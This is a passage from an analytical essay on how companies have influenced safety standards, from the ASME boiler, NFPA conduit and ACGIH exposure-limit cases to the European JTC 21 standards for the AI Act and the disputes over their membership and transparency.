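In the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, the NSA decided which of its letters the reviewers could read. A company facing a lawsuit has less choice about what it discloses. Lawyers in the United States can also question witnesses under oath before trial, and they have uncovered dinners, phone calls and drafts that committee minutes did not record. Archives can be just as revealing if an official kept the correspondence. Two researchers found one such letter in the files about 25 years after it was written. The chairman of a committee that set limits for chemicals in workplace air had sent it to a smelting company in 1961, marked "Not to be sent to files".

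### A question about boilers and the man who answered it

A low-water cutoff stops the fuel to a boiler when the water level drops too low. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller was a major manufacturer of these devices. Hydrolevel, a much smaller company, sold a cutoff with a short time delay and had just won one of McDonnell & Miller's customers. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) determined whether a delay was acceptable. The code was advisory, but many federal, state and local rules incorporated it.

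James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. In March 1971, he and some colleagues had dinner at a Chicago hotel with the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. ASME's own lawyer described the dinner to the U.S. Supreme Court, according to the transcript of the oral argument in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). The main topic was how to get an answer from ASME that would help McDonnell & Miller compete unfairly with Hydrolevel. James and Hardin then helped write a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and a McDonnell & Miller sales official signed it.

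ASME received thousands of such inquiries a year. Its secretary had no routine answer to this one, so he passed it to Hardin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee. ASME allowed Hardin to draft a reply without consulting the other members as long as it was "unofficial". He wrote that a cutoff must operate immediately, which in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. The reply went out on ASME's stationery, signed by a full-time employee, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel. ASME's lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that both the inquiry and the reply were "loaded".

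This resembles the example in which B trusts A's approval without knowing that A works for the sponsor. Boiler buyers gave weight to the reply because it came from ASME, and they had no way of knowing that its author had helped to write the question. Because the people who interpret a standard can change what it requires after it is adopted, the scheme could work without changing the code's text, and someone studying only drafts and votes would have missed it.

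Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction, but customers remained wary even after the committee replied. When James's part in the inquiry became public, Hydrolevel sued. The other defendants settled, while ASME argued that it shouldn't be liable for the actions of two volunteers who had served another company and brought ASME no benefit.

In *American Soc'y of Mech. Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against ASME. The majority relied on "apparent authority", the principle that an organisation is responsible for people who appear to speak on its behalf, because their words carry its reputation. The majority also reasoned that if ASME were liable only for schemes it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing. ASME was in the best position to prevent the abuse of its name, so the majority wanted it to have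 a reason to do so. Three of the nine justices dissented.

ASME later tightened its procedures by requiring at least five people, instead of two, to review an interpretation before its release, and it began publishing its replies. Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp* presents the case to engineers as a warning about conflicts of interest. Publication probably matters as much as the extra reviewers, because it lets a rival company object before a salesman takes the interpretation to its customers.

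### 230 new members for one vote

The makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside buildings, influenced a safety standard much more openly. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises the National Electrical Code every three years, and most American states and large cities adopt it as law. In 1978 Carlon, a company owned by Indian Head, asked the NFPA to add its plastic conduit to the code. A panel of experts first rejected the proposal and then approved it. The proposal then had to pass at the NFPA's annual meeting in May 1980, where anyone who had been a member for at least 30 days could vote.

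Allied Tube & Conduit agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members just before the meeting. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. The transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), records Allied's lawyer conceding that these people included sales agents and the wife of a sales director. With the other companies' recruits, the steel side had 230 votes. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting, where, according to the Court's later opinion, group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals.

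The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members supported plastic conduit by 390 to 164, and the recruits' votes caused the defeat. Rules that balance committee seats would not have prevented this, because the steel companies won at the open meeting that followed.

Carlon appealed within the NFPA and lost, then sued. The jury found that Allied hadn't violated the NFPA's rules and that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal. But it also found that Allied had "subverted" the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, which US antitrust law triples.

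A company can follow all of a standards body's rules and still have to pay damages. Competitors who jointly decide which rival products customers may use are normally breaking antitrust law. Courts tolerate this in standards bodies because good standards help buyers, and because the procedures are supposed to make decisions depend on technical merit. The Supreme Court's majority therefore reasoned that literal compliance with the rules isn't enough, and that the rules must also be capable of keeping companies from biasing the result in their own commercial interest. A rule that allows one side to buy 230 votes a month before the meeting doesn't prevent that bias.

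Justice Scalia challenged this reasoning at oral argument, asking how breaking the spirit of a private organisation's rules could make a restraint of trade unreasonable. He compared packing a meeting to clever politics in the Iowa caucuses, but ultimately sided with Carlon.

Allied's other defence was that it had been lobbying. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, businesses may join forces to seek laws that hurt their competitors, even by dishonest means. Allied's lawyer argued that winning a vote at the NFPA was in practice a way of writing legislation, because 26 states had adopted the code word for word and another 19 had adopted it with amendments. The trial judge accepted this defence and overturned the jury's verdict, but the appeals court reinstated it. The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision by seven votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp.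 v. Indian Head, Inc*. According to LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the doctrine doesn't protect a company that conspires to influence a private standards body when the private action itself directly harms competition.

The judgment is limited because Carlon sought damages only for sales it lost when buyers and inspectors chose to rely on the code. It gave up any claim for sales lost because a state had made the code law. The more completely governments adopt a standard, the less of the damage a company can recover in this way.

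It isn't clear that the steel companies made anyone less safe. Allied's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that both lower courts had accepted that there was scientific evidence at the time that plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire. The NFPA's directors still had doubts about its safety when they refused Carlon's last request. In 1984 the NFPA allowed the product, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. So Allied's conduct easily meets the part of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture that concerns the industry's intent. Whether it also meets the part that requires a shift away from the public interest is debatable, because the members who voted for plastic conduit may have been wrong about how it burns.

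### Exposure limits that rested on a phone call

The committee whose chairman wrote the 1961 letter belonged to the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Despite its name, the ACGIH is a private association with no formal ties to the government. Since 1946 it has published Threshold Limit Values, the concentrations of chemicals in workplace air that it believes nearly all workers can breathe repeatedly without harm. Many countries in Europe and Asia have relied on these limits. Almost the entire 1968 list became enforceable US law after Congress passed a workplace safety act in 1970.

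Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed the ACGIH's published justifications for nearly 600 substances. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important in setting the limits for 89 of them and found no other basis for the limits on another 15, a total of 104, or more than one in six. They admit that "important" was a judgement and that other experts would produce a slightly different list. But because they reviewed every substance, their count, unlike a famous lawsuit, gives some idea of how common the practice was.

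The researchers had little success in finding the original information. Nine of the 17 companies they approached sent documents or commented on their work. Dow Chemical, which was asked about 33 chemicals, sent nothing. The ACGIH had no files, and its board refused to let the researchers see the minutes of the previous ten years. Herbert Stokinger, the committee's former chairman, said that some of the information had come only by telephone. Most of what survived was in a government laboratory, because some of the committee's members had been federal employees.

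Some of the evidence was very thin. The ACGIH cited many years of experience in the rubber industry as evidence that zinc stearate dust was harmless, but the company behind that statement told the researchers that there had been no organised study of exposed workers. The assurance that industrial experience with ethylenimine, which causes cancer in animals, had been good came from a letter by a Dow doctor, in which he reported what a German company's doctor had told him by phone that day about a study of 144 workers. Apparently neither company ever published the study.

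In another case, DuPont exposed six rats to an iron compound. The ACGIH's summary mentions that none died, but not that all six had shrunken testicles. Castleman and Ziem couldn't tell whether DuPont had told the committee about the shrunken testicles. Either the committee saw the full report and missed or omitted the finding, or it relied on a summary from the company that sold the compound.

From 1970, company scientists also served on the committee as consultants. Theodore Torkelson of Dow was primarily responsible for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, which Dow produced. James Morgan of DuPont was responsible for dimethyl sulfate, and DuPont was its only American manufacturer.

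The limit for vinyl chloride was 500 parts per million. Torkelson and his colleagues had found harm in animals at 100 parts per million, and in 1961 they published a recommendation of 50. The committee proposed that figure a few years later. Stokinger then met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, who told him that a limit of 50 might be too low. Torkelson suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee put off the change. In 1971 it lowered the limit to 200. In 1974 the public learned that workers had died of a rare liver cancer. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, then set a limit of 1 part per million, which the industry met while continuing to grow. The ACGIH followed in 1977 with a limit of 5.

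Companies could skew a committee's evidence without lying. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo stressing the importance of sending data to the ACGIH, particularly where DuPont considered a limit too low. If every manufacturer did this, the committee would hear mostly about chemicals that seemed safer than expected, even if each report was accurate.

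Asbestos is probably the worst case. Egilman and Reinert, in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value*, argue that people already knew the limit was inadequate when it was first proposed. The ACGIH kept it from 1946 to 1970. Castleman and Ziem write that by 1964 it was clear that nearly half of the workers who installed asbestos insulation were dying of cancer or asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, after average exposures not very different from the limit. Some of the evidence about how the industry dealt with researchers comes from the asbestos company Manville's files, which the US Justice Department obtained. Castleman and Egilman have both testified for people suing asbestos companies, which gave them unusual knowledge of such papers but also put them on one side of the dispute.

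### The committee's defence and later studies

The committee had few alternatives to asking companies for information. Before 1970, nobody could force an American manufacturer to disclose what it knew about its chemicals, and university researchers depended on industry for funding and access to factories. Stokinger had complained publicly for years that companies sent him too little. Even in the 1980s, the committee's annual budget was $30,000, most of it spent on travel and hotels. He replied to the criticism in a 1988 article, asking in its title whether there was any alternative to the limits.

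Private contact sometimes led to stricter limits and sometimes to looser ones. At a meeting with the car and lead industries in 1970, a General Motors hygienist acknowledged that his company used a lead limit of 0.15 milligrams per cubic metre, below the ACGIH's 0.20. The ACGIH committee then returned to 0.15. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's best-known medical expert, wrote confidentially that he would not risk exposing workers to the ACGIH's limits for the lead compounds in petrol, and that he wanted the ACGIH to drop these limits quietly. The committee asked for data instead. On 1 April 1968 DuPont told it, apparently by phone, that workers exposed to more than the limit had urine tests not much above a "high normal". The committee met over the next two days and raised both limits.

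The ACGIH also maintained that the company scientists were only consultants and didn't vote on the limits. Castleman and Ziem call this deceptive. The defence does seem weak, since a person who drafts the justification for a limit can influence it more than someone who votes on 50 limits in an afternoon. In 1989 the ACGIH published operating guidelines for the committee.

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, used a different method to test the limits themselves. They went back to the studies of people that the ACGIH had cited in 1976 and extracted 158 data sets that gave both the exposure and the share of people harmed. Even at or below the official limits, most of the studies found some harm. The limits bore little relation to how many people had been harmed but closely tracked the exposures measured in the factories. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee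 had tended to choose levels that industry could already achieve. This is more damaging than the missing letters because the evidence was published and anyone on the committee could have checked it.

In 1989 OSHA based a broad regulation on these limits, although the government's research institute had recommended its own limits for many of the same substances. For 59 substances with both figures, OSHA's limit was typically two and a half times as high as the institute's, and in the most extreme case 1,000 times as high. A federal appeals court struck down the regulation in 1992, partly because OSHA hadn't justified each limit separately. As a result, many of the limits from 1968 are still in force, and what companies told the committee by phone in the 1960s can still affect the air in American factories.

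### Private standards that were not lax

*Setting Safety Standards* (1990), by the political scientist Ross Cheit, compared private and government standards for grain elevators, aircraft fires, wood stoves and gas heaters without a chimney, and found that the private ones weren't uniformly weaker. This is evidence against concluding from the cases above that industry shouldn't write safety standards at all. Grain elevators came closest to fitting the suspicion that private standards are weaker, because OSHA's rule was tougher on the dust that causes explosions. For wood stoves, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission required only a warning label and safety information, while a private testing laboratory had a detailed technical standard.

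Cheit found that private committees and government agencies failed in different ways. Private committees tended to start earlier, knew more about the technology and kept revising their standards. Agencies usually acted after accidents and against an industry ready to sue, and they seldom returned to a finished rule. A government rule that is strict on paper can therefore arrive late and then go out of date.

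Four pairs of standards are too few to establish how often private standards are adequate. Cheit also chose hazards that a government agency had taken up, and a private committee may work harder when an agency might step in. For example, in 1980 the Commission required chimney-free heaters to have a sensor that shuts them off when oxygen runs low. It withdrew the rule in 1984 because the private standard by then covered what the rule did. It is hard to say whether the rule or the private standard deserves the credit.

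### The saw that stops

The table saw industry resisted a safety device that clearly worked. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, built a saw that passes a weak electrical signal through its blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal and triggers a brake, which stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. The user gets a nick instead of losing a finger. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates that table saw blades injure around 30,000 people a year in the United States, several thousand of whom suffer amputations.

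Gass offered licences to the major manufacturers, but none of them adopted the brake. He founded SawStop to make saws with the brake himself, and in 2003 he asked the Commission to require such a system. The private standard, which manufacturers' representatives helped write, came to require better blade guards but not a brake. The Commission proposed a mandatory rule in 2017, revised it in 2023 and withdrew it in 2025, so American manufacturers can still sell table saws without the device.

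The manufacturers had some reasonable objections. The brake made cheap saws considerably more expensive, wet wood could set it off, and it destroyed the blade. SawStop also held the patents, so a requirement would have given it a large part of the market. When Bosch began selling a saw with its own way of protecting fingers, SawStop persuaded a US trade agency to block its import. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up one key patent if the rule took effect. An earlier offer like this would have tested whether the manufacturers objected to the cost or to the brake itself. Farrell and Simcoe's advice to reduce what is at stake applies well to this dispute.

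SawStop sued the manufacturers in 2014. It claimed that they had agreed in 2001 not to license the brake and had then kept it out of the private standard. An appeals court allowed the licensing claim to go ahead but rejected the claims about the standard, because SawStop could still sell its saws. The licensing claim later failed because SawStop had brought it too late, and no court decided whether the manufacturers had made such an agreement.

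### What antitrust law deters

Hydrolevel, Carlon and SawStop all had something to sell. Antitrust law protects competition, so it works best when a standard shuts out a rival that can prove lost sales and has enough money at stake to pay lawyers. A standard that is too weak usually shuts out nobody. No competitor lost sales when the ACGIH raised its limits for lead compounds, and the workers who breathed the compounds had no antitrust claim. Lawsuits therefore reveal far more about standards that exclude products than about standards that are too weak, although weak standards are the greater worry in safety.

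Most informal pre-consultation is lawful. At oral argument in Allied Tube, the U.S. Supreme Court asked Carlon's lawyer whether competitors could agree that a product was dangerous, take public speaking lessons and publish a joint pamphlet against it. He had no objection if their data were correct, and called it "the essence of private standard-making". He thought the steel companies could probably also have phoned all their friends who were already members and urged them to attend. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission agreed that giving a standards body accurate technical information about a competitor's product would generally be legal. A company that briefs committee members one by one, as in Caillaud and Tirole's model, faces little antitrust risk if it tells the truth.

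The law gives companies a reason not to rig a vote or secretly answer their own questions, and it gives standards bodies a reason to watch for both. The number of schemes it prevents is unknown, because a scheme that a company drops on its lawyer's advice leaves no case file. Congress weakened the incentive for standards bodies in 2004. A body that follows open procedures and notifies the government of its activities now has to pay only actual damages instead of triple damages. The companies taking part don't get this protection. Congress presumably feared that ruinous damages would discourage useful standards, which is a fair concern for organisations run largely by volunteers.

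Lawsuits are also slow. The Supreme Court ruled on the boiler letter 11 years after Hardin wrote it, and on the NFPA vote eight years after it took place. If companies privately persuaded a committee to drop a demanding test from an AI safety standard, there might be no excluded competitor to sue them. People harmed by an untested system could sue later, but the developer could point out that it had met the standard. Chemical manufacturers have made a similar argument in injury cases, saying they had expected exposures to stay below the ACGIH's limits and so couldn't have foreseen any harm.

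## The European standards for the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Most public information about JTC 21 comes from people with a stake in it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published the harshest account, an investigation titled *Bias baked in*. The Commission, which needs the committee's standards, has defended the process in two letters. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which has experts on the committee, runs the committee's public newsletter. None of this is as revealing as the sworn testimony in the boiler case, but readers can partly check the accounts against one another.

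CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission published its first draft of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and in 2025 it revised the request to match the final law. The standards cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, while general-purpose models come under the separate Code of Practice. The Commission left out ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

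Gornet and Maxwell (2024) observe in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the AI Act is the first case of harmonised standards being used to show compliance with fundamental rights. An engineer can measure how hot an oven door gets, but how much worse a hiring system may treat one group than another is partly a moral question, so technical expertise does less to settle it. The usual defence of industry's influence, that companies know the technology, is therefore weaker here than for boilers or table saws.

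### Where positions form

JTC 21's experts draft standards in five working groups, where they speak as individuals. National delegations take the strategic decisions and cast the votes, based on positions their mirror committees have already settled. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that if he were acting for a company like Google, he would send his best people to Germany and France, repeat the message everywhere else, and solve the problem "before it comes to the table".

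Few countries publish who sits on their mirror committees. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members in three that do. People from industry made up more than half of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 Dutch members. Civil society had 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British ones. (Britain's standards body still takes part in European standardisation despite Brexit.) Fewer people do the work than are listed as members. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards, which fits the concentration Ingvarson measured in his ISO task group.

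Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed. But one JTC 21 expert said that tone and timing still leave the head plenty of discretion: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object." Microsoft also co-hosted the committee's February 2024 plenary at its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) states that national bodies take turns as host and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. The venue probably matters less than who leads the delegations.

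Many of the texts start outside the European standards bodies. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, called SC 42. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to give international standards priority where these meet European needs. According to JTC 21's published overview, more than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory identified the editors of seven of the international standards, and six of those editors represented companies. Consumer groups and trade unions with a place in JTC 21 don't automatically get one in SC 42. Several people described experts announcing at JTC 21 that they would discuss a file in SC 42, where some of their colleagues couldn't join them.

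The Commission doesn't see this as a problem in itself. It argues that some international standards had strong European participation and may suit the AI Act well, and says it will check each one before citing it.

Organisations from outside big business also hold some useful positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group on operational aspects, which wrote EN 18286 and is writing the standard on risk management. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness that it started with Small Business Standards in January 2023. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly observes. All four receive EU grants for their standards work, from an average of €366,000 a year for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. This money has to cover every industry they follow, from toys to lifts.

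### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to an expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21, large American technology companies pushed hard for 42001 to serve as that system. A company that already followed 42001 elsewhere would then have had little extra to do in Europe.

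However, Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, pointed out that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. The two texts also define risk differently. ISO's management standards treat it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

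Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects some disabled applicants, and fixing it would cost €2 million. Under ISO's definition, the company could weigh that cost against the fines and bad publicity it expects, and might decide not to fix the software. Under the Act's definition, the harm is to the applicants, and the company's savings don't reduce it. The expert who sat on both committees said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition until it came up in JTC 21. While 42001 was only voluntary, outsiders had less reason to care how it defined its terms.

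The dispute delayed the start of work on the quality management standard by more than a year. JTC 21 eventually agreed to write its own text, going through 42001 line by line and keeping what fitted. The Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 in SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor for this project. The European Commission made its own assessment of 42001 and, as it later told the Ombudsman, found "foundational differences" in how the two texts treated risk and in the purpose of their management systems. It ruled 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act.

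After that, the work went fairly smoothly. The working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). From 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, CEN and CENELEC also held an enquiry on adopting the international standard, 42001, directly as a European standard, though EN 18286 is the one meant to satisfy the Act.

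The biggest companies lost the best-known argument in JTC 21. Their opponents didn't need a majority, because they could point to a definition in the law and the Commission would refuse to cite a standard that ignored it. This is encouraging, but the case is well known because the companies failed. If they had quietly persuaded everyone, there would have been no year-long dispute for anyone to describe to an investigator.

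Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that the companies wanted the delay, since they preferred to keep the work at the international level, but the organisation offers no direct evidence of this. Farrell and Simcoe's war of attrition model provides a simpler explanation. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, also reports that members often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, so the fight over 42001 looks like a severe case of a common problem.

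### Two counts of the members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whom others described as involved. It found 143, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The other 29 were in none of these groups. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

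An anonymous expert with long experience in AI standardisation described people from seven countries raising their hands to give very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen an expert from one country defend a comment by a colleague from the same company in another country. The tactic may work even better in a working group than in a national vote, because the convenor judges consensus partly by who speaks up. Two witnesses can't show how often this happens, and neither described a clause that changed as a result.

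In January 2025 the Commission conceded that industry "still represents the majority of participants". But in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The later figure came from a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group had launched on 14 March 2025, only nine weeks after the Commission's earlier statement. The membership is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time. The two statements are more likely based on different classifications of the same people.

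Neither count is based on a good sample. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, the share working for companies or consultancies could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing people did, to 68%, if they all did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership online, which seems too confident, because a consultant can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn and a civil servant can't. Corporate Europe Observatory also couldn't confirm everyone's membership.

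The questionnaire asked the members themselves, but the Commission didn't report how many answered or define "independents". People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to reply. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, where the public can't check them.

That last omission could explain the whole disagreement. A self-employed consultant might well tick "independent", but Corporate Europe Observatory counts all consultants with industry. The table shows how the breakdown of its 143 people changes when some of the consultants change category.

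| Treatment of the 24 consultants | Industry, including remaining consultants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All count as industry | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| Seven count as independent | 71 (49.7%) | 72 (50.3%) |
| All count as independent | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

Moving seven of the 24 consultants out of the industry count is enough to turn industry's majority into a minority. Some consultants should be moved because they may have no client with an interest in the text, but not all of them, since Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee and work for large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large corporations also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, and at meetings the others learn only a person's name and country, so JTC 21's members,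 like B in the earlier example, often can't tell whose approval to trust.

A headcount would be a poor measure of influence even if everyone agreed on the categories. If a handful of people write the text, who they are matters more than whether industry has 45% or 55% of the names. The civil society experts Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed were few but very active, and they believed they were making a difference. Trade unionists and consumer advocates had told Galvagna in 2022 that their work changed little. Both groups may be right, because the AI committee attracts more of these experts than most committees do, and the Commission knows several of the participating organisations by name, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

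### What outsiders may see

The internal platform holds the minutes and a members' list, which shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Participants accept a code of conduct, which Corporate Europe Observatory quotes as a promise not to reveal the identity or affiliation of anyone else present. The full rule is narrower, since it applies only when someone uses information that isn't in the official minutes, and the other person can consent to being named. These limits help outsiders little because they can't read the minutes. One participant from a non-profit organisation didn't feel free even to say who was on the committee.

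Commission officials see much more, since seven of them follow JTC 21 as observers and a limited number can log in to the platform. Yet when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the minutes of one working group and the experts' affiliations, the Commission answered in August 2025 that it didn't receive minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. That may well be accurate, because an official can read a document on another organisation's platform without the Commission keeping a copy, but it does little to help someone find out who wrote a rule.

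The legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission maintains that this applies to a standard only after it has cited it in the Official Journal. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they can't find out which alternatives the working group rejected, or at whose request.

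The Commission also makes a reasonable case for involving industry. Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how companies build AI systems, and companies will be the main users of the specification. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. As the Commission points out, such rules would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems.

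But Corporate Europe Observatory also asked that affiliations be made public and that consultants be required to name their clients, neither of which would exclude anyone. The Commission's answers to these requests are weaker. It cited data protection in 2025 and the private status of CEN and CENELEC in 2026, and said that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect their business model. Publishing drafts might reduce sales of standards, but publishing a list of employers seems unlikely to.

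The Commission relies more on checking drafts than on knowing who wrote them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. The Commission had used consultants from Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards, but for AI it decided to use its own staff. In late 2025 it told the group writing the cybersecurity standard that the draft wasn't yet good enough to confer a presumption of conformity, and the group began rewriting it. NIST had no such in-house expertise when it accepted the NSA's assurances about Dual_EC_DRBG.

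These checks are also a form of informal pre-consultation. The Commission and JTC 21's leaders both previewed the cybersecurity draft before its public enquiry, and the Commission has since promised to assess every requested standard at that stage. This saves everyone from voting on a text that the Commission would later reject, but it also means that the Commission, a public authority that is formally only an observer, can get a clause changed before the public has seen it. Most people would find this less worrying than a company doing the same, but the change is just as hard for outsiders to trace.

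### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry that September. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but considered the secrecy of minutes and membership unresolved. She noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest could also require releasing documents from the drafting stage. She wanted her staff to ask Commission officials what legal instruments the Commission had to demand more openness.

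On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case without finding maladministration. The official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives her reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it subjected their standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approval, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless stressed that procedures for designing such measures should be transparent. She also encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission doesn't have to follow.

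The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later mentioned the request for transparency in its headline. Both sides can cite part of the result in their favour, but the decision doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so she was judging how the Commission had behaved towards them. The inquiry took 14 months, while EN 18286 went from the start of its public enquiry to legal effect in less than 12.

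### The October 2025 shortcuts

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. By the autumn of 2025, JTC 21 was clearly going to be late. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, intervened twice. On 30 September they postponed any new JTC 21 project that the Commission hadn't asked for, until the requested standards had been through their public enquiries. In mid-October they adopted two exceptional measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

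Under the first measure, JTC 21 was asked to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments", as CEN-CENELEC put it. Normally a draft can't move on until the working group reaches consensus. The second measure allowed publication straight after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote.

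Together, the two changes leave people outside the small group few chances to insist on a correction, though either alone would be fairly mild. A working group member who notices a mistake can comment on it, but the drafters formally no longer need that member's agreement. Comments made during the enquiry don't change the version about to appear, so a country that notices the mistake then can only vote against the whole draft or wait for the next version. Choosing "already-active" experts makes sense when time is short, but it also favours people who had enough time and money to be active.

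CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. They had consulted their institutional partners and the four EU-funded organisations for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. Every draft would still go to its working group and then to an enquiry open to all. ETUC reports that some experts in the working groups still objected. JTC 21's chair worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. The Commission supported the boards.

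At the committee's plenary in Copenhagen that November, for which about 200 people from 22 European countries had registered, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) for December partly supports this explanation. The group drafting the standard on datasets was still appealing for contributions two and a half years after the Commission's request. But the experts on risk management faced more than 400 requests to reconsider points in their draft. A small drafting group could help where contributors are scarce, but where there are many objections, it saves time mainly by limiting how many people can argue.

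The new calendar also set strict time limits for dealing with comments. The working group had already set aside contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the risk management standard sooner. It planned to take up the catalogue as a separate project in 2026. A company might therefore get the standard some time before it gets the list of risks to look for.

The timeline of EN 18286 shows roughly how much time skipping the formal vote could save. About 29 months passed between the Commission's first request and the opening of the public enquiry. Adoption came less than six months after the enquiry ended, including the formal vote that the standard seems to have had. Dropping that stage would have saved less time than the committee lost over 42001. The vote was easy to cut, but most of the delay arose before the enquiry, in the part of the process that leaves the fewest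 public records.

JTC 21 planned to open the enquiry on logging, transparency and human oversight on 23 January 2026 and the one on accuracy and robustness on 11 February. The draft on conformity assessment, which covers how a provider shows that its system meets the Act, was also due to enter its enquiry by February. An enquiry on a separate international draft on logging was already open and due to close on 10 February. EN 18286 was the first standard to be completed, with legal effect from 14 October.

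### Postponing the law and speeding up the system

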